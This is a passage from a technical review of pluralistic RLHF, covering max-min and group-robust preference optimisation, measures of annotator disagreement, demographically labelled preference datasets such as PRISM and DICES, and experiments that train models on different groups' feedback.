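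Another problem is that GPT-4 both labelled the training data and scored the results. A high win rate shows that the policy learned GPT-4's reading of an instruction, which may differ from what real people with that taste would like. The win rates hint at such a difference. If two groups wanted exactly opposite things, each win for one would be a loss for the other, so their win rates would add up to 100%. The totals are within about 1 point of 100% for the 10:1 models, but between 110% and 118% for max-min. An answer can hardly be both friendlier and less friendly than Tulu's, so GPT-4 was probably rewarding general quality as well as the trait in the instruction.

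Finding the groups was also easier than it would be with real people. The algorithm had put every user in the right cluster by the fourth round, but there were exactly two kinds of user, the researchers had set it to find two clusters, and everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction. Real annotators may agree with one group about tone and another about politics, and researchers don't know in advance how many groups there are.

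### When the worst-off group has little data

The GPT-2 experiment tested only a 20% minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated it with minorities from 1% to 20%. The minority's score under max-min training got worse as its share fell, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority was about 20%, the share used in the original experiment.

The problem is the small group's reward model. Max-min can give that group full control of the policy, but it learns the group's reward only from the group's own comparisons. The error in a learned reward is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a 1% minority's reward has about ten times the error of the reward for the other 99%. The policy may end up optimizing for those errors.

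Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this problem by letting groups share what they have in common. They write the reward of group u as

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u.

Here φ is a list of features of the prompt and response, taken from a language model's last layer. B is a matrix with K columns, each describing a trait that people might care about, such as brevity. The weights w_u measure how much group u cares about each trait. The model learns B from everyone's comparisons, so the minority's data only have to determine K weights, and K can be as small as 2.

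According to the team's theorem, the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's own size. That can't be right as stated, since it would mean that a group that supplied a single comparison is understood as well as one that supplied a million. Although the traits can be learned from everyone's choices, a group's weights can be learned only from its own.

The experiments used groups that partly agreed. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority scored reviews 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on a Socratic style of asking guiding questions. GPT-2 wrote the reviews, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved the problems. The table gives the minority's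 average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min with the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

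For reviews, shared traits helped at every minority size. With a 1% minority, they closed 44% of the gap to a policy trained on the true rewards, and the majority gained even more, with its score rising from 0.445 to 0.693. This suggests that a badly learned minority reward can hurt both groups.

The mathematics results are mixed. Shared traits helped minorities of 10% or less, but ordinary max-min did better at 15% and 20%, where the minority has enough data to support its own reward model. At 5%, max-min left the minority with 0.137 and the majority with 0.687, the kind of imbalance the objective is meant to prevent. Oddly, the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5%. The paper's margins of error, about 0.003, are far too small to explain this, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

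Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a dialogue task with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The minority wanted only helpful answers, while the majority gave helpfulness a weight of 30% and harmlessness 70%. This time the majority had the lower score, so a max-min method should have helped the majority. With a 1% minority, shared traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. They count this as an improvement for the minority, but it is a worse result by the max-min standard because the lowest group score fell.

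These results don't show whether either max-min method beats a pooled reward, because the team compared the two methods only with each other and with a policy trained on the true rewards.

### Group robust preference optimisation

Max-min training can also do without separate reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea to DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Instead of minimising the average loss over all comparisons, they minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. (The method's acronym, GRPO, is also that of group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm that Mukherjee and colleagues used for their mathematics and dialogue tasks.)

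Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the algorithm draws a comparison and calculates its loss. It raises the weight of the group that supplied the comparison, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the policy in proportion to that group's weight. The algorithm corrects both updates for the group's size, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage because its comparisons are drawn less often.

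Each group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have average losses of 0.7 and 0.5, then with a step size of 0.01, the first group's weight would be about 2.7 times the second's after 500 steps. As the policy improves for the first group, its loss falls and the weights stop diverging.

The worst-off group is now the one whose choices the policy predicts worst, rather than the one with the lowest reward. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one group's rewards has no effect. But if the members of a group click at random, no policy can bring their average loss below log 2, or about 0.69, so the algorithm would keep giving weight to people whose labels contain no information.

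Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the trained model can give each group a different response instead of one answer for everybody. Groups still compete for the model's limited capacity and for influence over training, but this conflict is milder than the one in the impossibility theorem.

Ramesh and colleagues ran synthetic tests with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. The robust method had a lower worst-group error than ordinary DPO, whether the groups differed in size, in the kinds of response they compared, or in both. They also tried a simpler fix, weighting each comparison inversely to the size of its group. This came closer to the robust method's performance when the groups differed only in size. It had no effect when the groups were equal in size, because there was no imbalance to correct. The researchers acknowledge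 that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

They then used IPO to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. IPO is a variant of DPO that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme by aiming for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO predicted the worst-served country's answers more accurately than ordinary IPO and narrowed the differences in loss between countries.

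If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 questions. The starting model already ranked answers poorly for both countries. A group can therefore do badly for reasons other than being outnumbered, and balancing the data would not have identified these two as badly served.

The answers came from real people, but the preferences in the training data are partly artificial. For each question, the researchers treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. If 51% of Egyptians chose an answer, the data recorded it as Egypt's preference. This keeps a country from being outvoted by other countries, but it leaves the preferences of people who disagreed with their own country's majority out of the training data.

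A more recent experiment had a similar result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared rules for combining groups' feedback when each group keeps its own data, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. A rule that adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has served that group so far gave the fairest results, with competitive average scores. According to the paper, these questions may make it relatively easy to satisfy several groups at once, so tests with more conflicting preferences are needed. No model in these experiments has more than 7 billion parameters.

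### Should the worst-off group decide?

A common worry about max-min is that it lets one extreme group set the outcome for everybody. Suppose 99% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0.3, while the other 1% value A at 0.2 and B at 0.3. If we ignore the KL penalty, max-min always chooses B, because the lowest value any group gives B is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for A. Compared with choosing A, each user in the small group gains 0.1, everyone else loses 0.7, and average utility falls from 0.992 to 0.3.

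The outcome would be the same if the small group were one user in a million. A group that dislikes nearly every answer can therefore control the policy indefinitely, even if each change barely helps it. If the clustering step puts a few hostile or careless annotators in a group of their own, max-min could give them that control, whereas pooled training would give them little influence.

Defenders of max-min can reply that it may bring other groups down to the worst-off group's level but won't push them below it, because they would then be the worst off themselves. In the example, everyone ends up at 0.3. Egalitarians may think this loss is justified in some settings, for instance when the answers concern access to medical care and the small group has no other source of help, but it is much harder to defend when the disagreement is about jokes.

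A more practical reply is to give up the pure form of the objective. Ramesh and colleagues concede that it may be overly conservative and reduce average performance, and they offer a version with a parameter that trades the worst group's result against the average. One simple way to do this is to maximise

(1 − χ) · average utility + χ · utility of the worst-off group,

where χ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, A scores 0.992 − 0.792χ and B scores 0.3, so the policy switches to B only when χ exceeds about 0.87. A small group with a mild complaint no longer decides the outcome, but one that stands to lose a great deal still has extra influence. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of the parameter for future work. It is an ethical choice as much as a technical one, since it sets how much the majority should give up for the minority.

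Any version that compares groups by reward also has the earlier problem that preference comparisons don't fix the zero point of a group's rewards. In the conference version of their paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) argue that assuming linear rewards makes the groups comparable. But this works only if no choice of weights can add the same amount to every response's reward, and even then the zero point comes from the features rather than from people's preferences.

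The same problem undermines one of their theoretical results. They claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose reward would produce the most varied policy if used alone, and their estimate of how much data max-min needs depends on this claim. But adding 10 to all of a group's rewards can move it from worst off to best off without changing its ideal policy, so the variety of that policy doesn't show which group is worst off. MaxMin-RLHF has the same problem in step 5, where it compares the groups' scores directly. Without a common reference point, arbitrary differences in how the reward models were initialised could determine which group the policy serves.

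## How much disagreement in real preference data follows group lines

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated groups whose members agreed with each other but whose preferences opposed those of other groups. Real annotators disagree a lot, but characteristics such as age, race or country predict an individual's judgement poorly. Groups do differ on some questions, particularly about safety. The usual statistics are bad at detecting such differences, so researchers still dispute how large the differences are.

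### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the chance that two annotators shown the same pair of responses pick the same one. If a share p of annotators prefers y₁, raw agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, as they would if every pair split annotators 84 to 16. In HH-RLHF the rate is about 63%, which corresponds to a split of roughly 75 to 25.

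Two people who flip coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the two rates above become 0.46 and 0.26. When annotators also report how strongly they prefer a response, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises strong, opposite preferences much more than a difference of one step on the rating scale.

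Neither number reveals who disagrees with whom. For that, one can compare agreement within groups and between them. If group A picks y₁ at rate a and group B at rate b, then

average agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (a − b)².

In the earlier example with rates of 88% and 12%, two members of the same group agree 79% of the time and two members of different groups 21%. A gap that large is easy to see. But with rates of 60% and 40%, the figures are 52% and 48%, even though the two majorities want different answers. The gap in agreement is the square of the difference between the groups' rates, so a moderate conflict between groups barely shows up in agreement statistics.

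Low agreement can also come from people who answer at random. Even if nobody answered the same question twice, researchers can test for this by checking whether each person departs from the consensus in a consistent way. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this with ratings of emotional scenarios. Participants agreed only modestly. The average of about 3.7 raters had a reliability of 0.44, which implies roughly 0.18 for a single rater. But when the researchers split each person's ratings into halves, the departures from consensus in the two halves correlated at 0.66. People can therefore disagree with one another and still be consistent, though this study concerned emotions, not chatbot answers.

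*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a related check for ratings of harmful prompts. The check compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within one type of harm with how much they vary across random sets of prompts the same annotator rated. If the two are about equal, knowing the type of harm does not help predict how that annotator will respond. The check is imperfect because two prompts about the same type of harm can differ in severity, and a careful annotator would rate them differently.

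A further approach is to divide up the variance of the ratings. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), for example, models each rating as

rating = overall average + effect of the item + effect of the rater + remainder.

Researchers can split the rater effect again, into the average of the rater's demographic group and the rater's own deviation from that average. The share of variance that the group averages account for is called eta squared (unrelated to choice sharpness, η).

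Raters may account for a large share of the variance only because some people score everything generously, which doesn't affect comparisons. Groups conflict when they rank the responses to the same prompt differently, and even then group membership can account for a small share. If one group picks y₁ 60% of the time and another group of equal size picks it 40% of the time, group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance in their votes.

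### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's creators had left the pairs with high disagreement out of the original release.

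A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

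The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair can have more than one cause, and the table omits two rare ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
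| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes. This is a good reason to stop treating every minority label as noise, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. Annotators might disagree about two answers of different lengths because their tastes differ or because some of them were careless. To show that taste is responsible, researchers would need to find the same people repeatedly choosing the shorter answer. The classification was also partly subjective, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 when three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset.

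We also can't tell from these categories whether the disagreement follows group lines. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and points out that they interact. People from different communities may read the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways, so an ambiguous prompt and a group difference can both explain the same disagreement.

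### Datasets that record who answered

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Participants described their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The samples from the United States and Britain roughly match the census, but the full sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

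Since participants wrote their own prompts, groups may rate models differently because they ask about different things. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between identity and topic, and 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. They also found clusters of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Individuals' preferences still differed within these clusters.

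In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited raters across four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, and later dropped 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 judged a conversation safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure 6% of the time. A second set covers 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

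Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, who were paid to choose the best of four answers. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. In contrast, HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and no record of who made which choice. Its 169,352 comparisons came from 115 annotators, and 28 of those annotators made most of the comparisons.

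| | PRISM | DICES, smaller set | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 104 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | United States | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Task | Rate up to four answers | Judge whether a conversation is safe | Choose the best of four answers |
| People per prompt | 1 | 104 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Judgements per person | 19 comparisons (median) | 350 conversations | 67 comparisons (median) |

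Each dataset has a different weakness. PRISM includes many kinds of people, but they share hardly any prompts. In DICES, many of the same items are rated by everyone, but there are few people, and they judge safety rather than choose between answers. Community Alignment has some overlap, but ten people per prompt are too few to compare groups on a single prompt.

### Evidence that groups differ

The strongest evidence comes from DICES because everybody rated the same conversations, so differences in what people asked can't explain differences in ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses these ratings with multilevel models, which estimate the effects of conversations, raters and groups together. These models pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, so a few unusual raters are less likely to look like a group difference. The researchers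 compared seven such models and found that the effects of race, gender and age depended on one another and on the conversation, including how harmful it was.

However, crossing five racial groups, three age groups and two genders divides the 104 raters into 30 cells, with an average of about 3.5 people in each. A multilevel model helps with such sparse data, but it can't show that three people represent everyone in their demographic group.

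The main model in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics to a common baseline, so in this model age has the same effect whatever a person's politics. To check this simplification, the researchers looked at how often each combination of groups declared a tie between two LLMs. This check would reveal differences in uncertainty, but it can miss differences in preference, because two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer opposite LLMs.

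Aroyo and colleagues also report that white raters formed larger majorities than other groups, and multiracial raters smaller ones. These figures measure agreement within each group, and two groups that each agree internally may also agree with each other. There was a larger difference between the crowd and Google's in-house safety experts, whose label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In most of these cases the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe. The labels therefore depend on who gives them, but the experts and the crowd differ in role and training as well as values.

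In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans who picked the chatbot they rated highest on average, which everyone then had to use. When all the panel members were white, non-white users were worse off than under a representative panel, but the population as a whole appeared to be better off.

The chatbots' rankings also varied by region. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced different rankings. In the American sample, the most popular model was the top choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. This may reflect both disagreement between people and individuals preferring different models on different questions.

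### Evidence that demographics explain little

Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a separate survey of nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Of the other three, typically one leaned towards one side of a value dimension, one leaned towards the opposite side, and one stayed in the middle. Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either religion and tradition versus secular reasoning or physical and economic security versus self-expression.

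These dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride. On everyday prompts, the five countries had similar distributions, while people within each country varied widely. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were less political. The result is a reason not to predict what people want from a chatbot from their country's values.

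However, the variation within countries is weaker evidence of stable differences between people than it looks. A person's score is the average of the values in the answers they chose, excluding default answers. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, so if the two dimensions were about equally common, a typical American's score on each would be based on around three choices. Even people who chose at random among the three other answers would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing whether each person's choices on half the prompts predicted their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

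The countries also differed in how often participants picked the default, which the main analysis leaves out. Indians picked it 35% of the time, compared with 45% for Brazilians and 61% for Americans. Indian participants may have liked the default less, or translation or careless clicking may have made their choices more even across the four answers.

The most direct evidence against relying on group labels comes from attempts to predict individuals' judgements. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how particular annotators would judge subjective texts. The models predicted individuals poorly from demographic attributes alone, and better from an identifier for each annotator, which let them learn from that person's other judgements. Adding the attributes to the identifier didn't improve the predictions, and more detailed demographic profiles didn't seem to solve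 the problem.

The finding about adding attributes is weaker than it sounds because a person's identifier already determines their age, race and gender. With enough judgements from each person, the model can learn any group difference through the individuals. The poor performance of attributes alone is the stronger result. However, the researchers cite a 2023 study in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identifiers did, so which predicts better may depend on how much data each person provides.

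*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) describes two other studies with similar conclusions. In one, differences between individual annotators often exceeded differences between demographic groups. In the other, text difficulty and annotator sensitivity explained more of the variance than demographics did. The first study includes a warning about the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a group's average as if it described each member.

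In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted an offset and a slope to the ratings of each of 1,394 PRISM participants. The offset measures how generously a person rates, and the slope measures how strongly their ratings respond to a reward model's score. Compared with a single adjustment for everyone, these personal adjustments reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 8.6%, and by 7.6% when tested on each person's later ratings. Of six demographic traits, only gender had a detectable effect after correction for multiple tests (eta squared 0.018, or about a quarter of a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups).

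Raj concludes that demographic groups can't replace personal adjustments. That is true of how people use the rating scale, but it is little evidence about which answers they prefer. Men and women could use the slider identically and still want different answers about abortion. Adjusting the offsets alone produced an improvement of 7.5%, so most of what he measured is how generously people rate. He also proves that his adjustments don't change the order of any two responses as long as the slope is positive.

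### How averages hide large differences

Both bodies of evidence can be right if groups vote alike on most prompts and disagree sharply on a few. Suppose two equal groups each split 50–50 on 95 prompts out of 100. On the other five, one group picks y₁ 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. Group membership explains 64% of the variance in votes on those five prompts and none on the rest. The average across all 100 prompts is about 3%. A researcher who reported only that average would conclude that groups hardly matter, even though a pooled reward model would fail one group or the other on the five prompts.

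Differences between groups can also cancel out. If one group is stricter than another about medical advice but more relaxed about political jokes, a model with a single effect for each group may show no difference between them.

Finding such prompts takes many raters. In DICES, comparing the 25 white and 23 Black raters on a single conversation gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. A difference must therefore be nearly 30 points to be statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 17 differences that large across 350 conversations. With ten raters per prompt, as on many Community Alignment prompts, even huge differences would be hard to confirm on a single prompt. Researchers therefore have to sort prompts by topic before looking for differences, and they may sort them badly.

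A narrow choice of answers can also hide differences between groups. If all the candidate answers reflect the same values, people who hold other values can't express them by choosing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Small differences between groups in ordinary preference data may therefore partly reflect a lack of choice. Community Alignment used this prompting method for three of the four answers at the start of each conversation.

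### Which topics divide people

People agree far more about whether a chatbot should be accurate than about whether it should share their values. PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of about 15. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The models' rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

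Safety is another likely source of division. Refusals and safety concerns were common causes of disagreement in MultiPref but nearly absent from HelpSteer2, which suggests that the mix of prompts determines how much of this disagreement a dataset contains. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) reports that released reward models match some demographic groups' opinions on controversial topics better than others', but this finding is about models, not annotators.

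Factual and coding questions should divide groups less, because they often have answers anyone can check. But annotators still disagree when they miss an error or weigh it differently, and errors contributed to 24% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements. They may also want different amounts of explanation for the same correct answer. None of these datasets measures group differences on both coding and values with the same people and method, so the contrast is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

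### What follows for a pooled reward

If values differ between groups in stable ways, the earlier results about minorities apply directly, and balancing the annotators can help the smaller group. Developers can measure the loss by comparing how well the model serves each demographic group.

If the differences lie mostly within groups, that comparison can miss the loss. Suppose 70% of men and 70% of women prefer short answers, and the rest prefer long ones. The pooled reward favours short answers, so the other 30% of users are worse off, but men and women are equally satisfied on average. Balancing the annotators by gender would not change this. The theory still applies if the groups are defined by taste instead of demographics, and the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm sorts annotators this way. For this purpose, knowing which choices came from the same person is more useful than knowing that person's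 age or race.

Ambiguous prompts cause a different problem, because the same person might want either answer on different days. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes what the server does, and the other acts as the server by displaying a command prompt. A pooled reward has to favour one interpretation, but a chatbot could ask the user which one they meant. Learning separate rewards for different groups would help only if the groups tended to mean different things.

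Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models based on Llama 3 8B predicted similar reward gaps for pairs that divided annotators and pairs that didn't, whether the models were trained on every individual label or on the majority's choice. In principle, a pooled model trained on every label should at least give a smaller gap to pairs that divide people. Training on all the labels did make the model less confident about MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, lowering its average predicted preference from 79% to 67%. The model receives only the text, and it apparently didn't learn which texts divide people. Policy training would then push almost as hard towards one side of a real disagreement as towards an answer that everybody prefers.

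## Experiments that fit models to different groups' real feedback

Demographic traits predict individual choices poorly, but models trained on different groups' feedback might still behave differently. Researchers can test this by keeping the prompts, starting model and training method the same and changing only whose labels they use. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with real people's ratings and also measured the effects of several technical choices.

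### How the groups' ratings differed

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five prompts with a response to each, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. On any one quality, raters gave different ratings for about 85% of responses.

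All the prompts were about gender. Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an open model without safety filters, wrote the responses and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The responses people rated therefore had real differences. That matters for training, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried could steer a model towards a given value when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling. But ratings of deliberately provocative text are weak evidence of how groups would rate help with everyday tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

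Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
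| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

The paper's summary reports the first odds ratio as "18% less toxic", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If a woman has a 40% chance of calling a response toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 means a man has a 35% chance. An odds ratio of 1.44 raises a 50% chance to 59%.

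Most traits had no detectable effect. Of the 70 coefficients the team estimated, seven were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any quality. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa.

### Whose feedback the model learns from

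Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, taking equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

Averaged over the seven models, toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's feedback than after training on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' feedback than after training on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' feedback than after training on Black participants'. When models were trained on ratings of one quality, the researchers found no significant effect on the other.

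Training on a different group's feedback therefore seems to change the model's behaviour, but these scores don't show that any group got a worse model. The emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and no participant rated the trained models. Black participants saw more emotional awareness than White participants did in the same responses, so the two groups may recognise it by different signs. A model trained on Black participants' feedback could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still suit them better.

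Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. If GPT-4o-mini's errors were random, they would mostly make the differences between models harder to detect. But if its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those White liberals would give, they could create or enlarge the differences, and a check by two experts can't rule this out.

A difference in the groups' average ratings doesn't explain the result either. If conservatives rated every response slightly higher than liberals did, both groups would still rank the responses in the same order, and DPO would learn from the same pairs. The models must have learned differences in which responses each group rated higher, or random variation between the samples.

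That variation could be considerable. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the 208 conservatives at most 1,040. The significance tests pool results from seven models, which averages out differences between the models. But all seven learned from the same participants, so pooling can't show how the results would change with a different 138 people. Training on two random halves of the White participants would have shown how far models diverge when there is no group difference to learn.

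### Does the choice of people matter more than technical choices?

The other three experiments varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm. The algorithms were DPO and group relative policy optimisation, which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the sample's average. The table shows how much each choice changed GPT-4o-mini's scores and lists the better-scoring option first.

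| Choice | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 | – |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 | – |
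| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 | – |
| Toxicity ratings alone instead of both kinds | 0.084 | Not significant |
| DPO instead of group relative policy optimisation | 0.139 | 0.055 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices affect models more than the choice of whose feedback to train on. This is true for toxicity. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and the gap between models trained on women's and men's feedback is about a seventh of that. But for emotional awareness, the political and racial gaps are nearly as large as the gap between the two algorithms, and more than half of the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings.

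Some of the technical effects may partly reflect how much data each version had, because the two-point scale left out neutral answers and keeping only unanimous ratings discarded about 85% of the responses. The comparison of algorithms may also be unfair, since group relative policy optimisation normally learns from scores for the model's own new responses, and people had rated only the original ones.

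The result on disagreement is the most relevant to pooling. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from a majority vote. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries information about safety and that a majority vote suppresses minority views. However, averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though it leaves one label per response and hides who disagreed, as a majority vote does. The benefit may therefore come from retaining the strength of the ratings rather than from preserving minority opinions.

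The majority vote was also weak, because with about three raters and five possible answers, there was often no majority. The team broke ties at random. The majority vote reduced toxicity only slightly more than a single rater's answer did (0.158 compared with 0.146). Larger panels might have given a different result.

Training on both kinds of rating at once reduced toxicity by 0.159, about a third less than training on toxicity ratings alone did, with no significant gain in emotional awareness. This resembles the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment.

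Technical choices and the choice of whose feedback to use also affect users differently. Most people in any group probably want less toxic answers, so a better rating scale could help nearly everyone. Switching from conservatives' to liberals' feedback may help one group and hurt the other, and the size of the change in GPT-4o-mini's score can't show whether that is fair.

### Calculating each person's gain or loss

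To find out who gains and who loses, researchers need a measure based on each person's own preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates those preferences from real choices and calculates how each person would fare under different rules. The "models" in this study are rules for choosing between two existing options, not fine-tuned language models.

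They assume linear utility, so the value a person places on a chatbot's answer is a weighted sum of features such as detail and warmth. They use the Bradley-Terry model to fit each person's weights to that person's own choices.

A model's impact is a list with one number per feature. Each number is how much more of that feature the model delivers, on average, than tossing a coin between the two options would. In symbols,

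impact = average over questions of (features of y₁ − features of y₂) · (P(model picks y₁) − ½),

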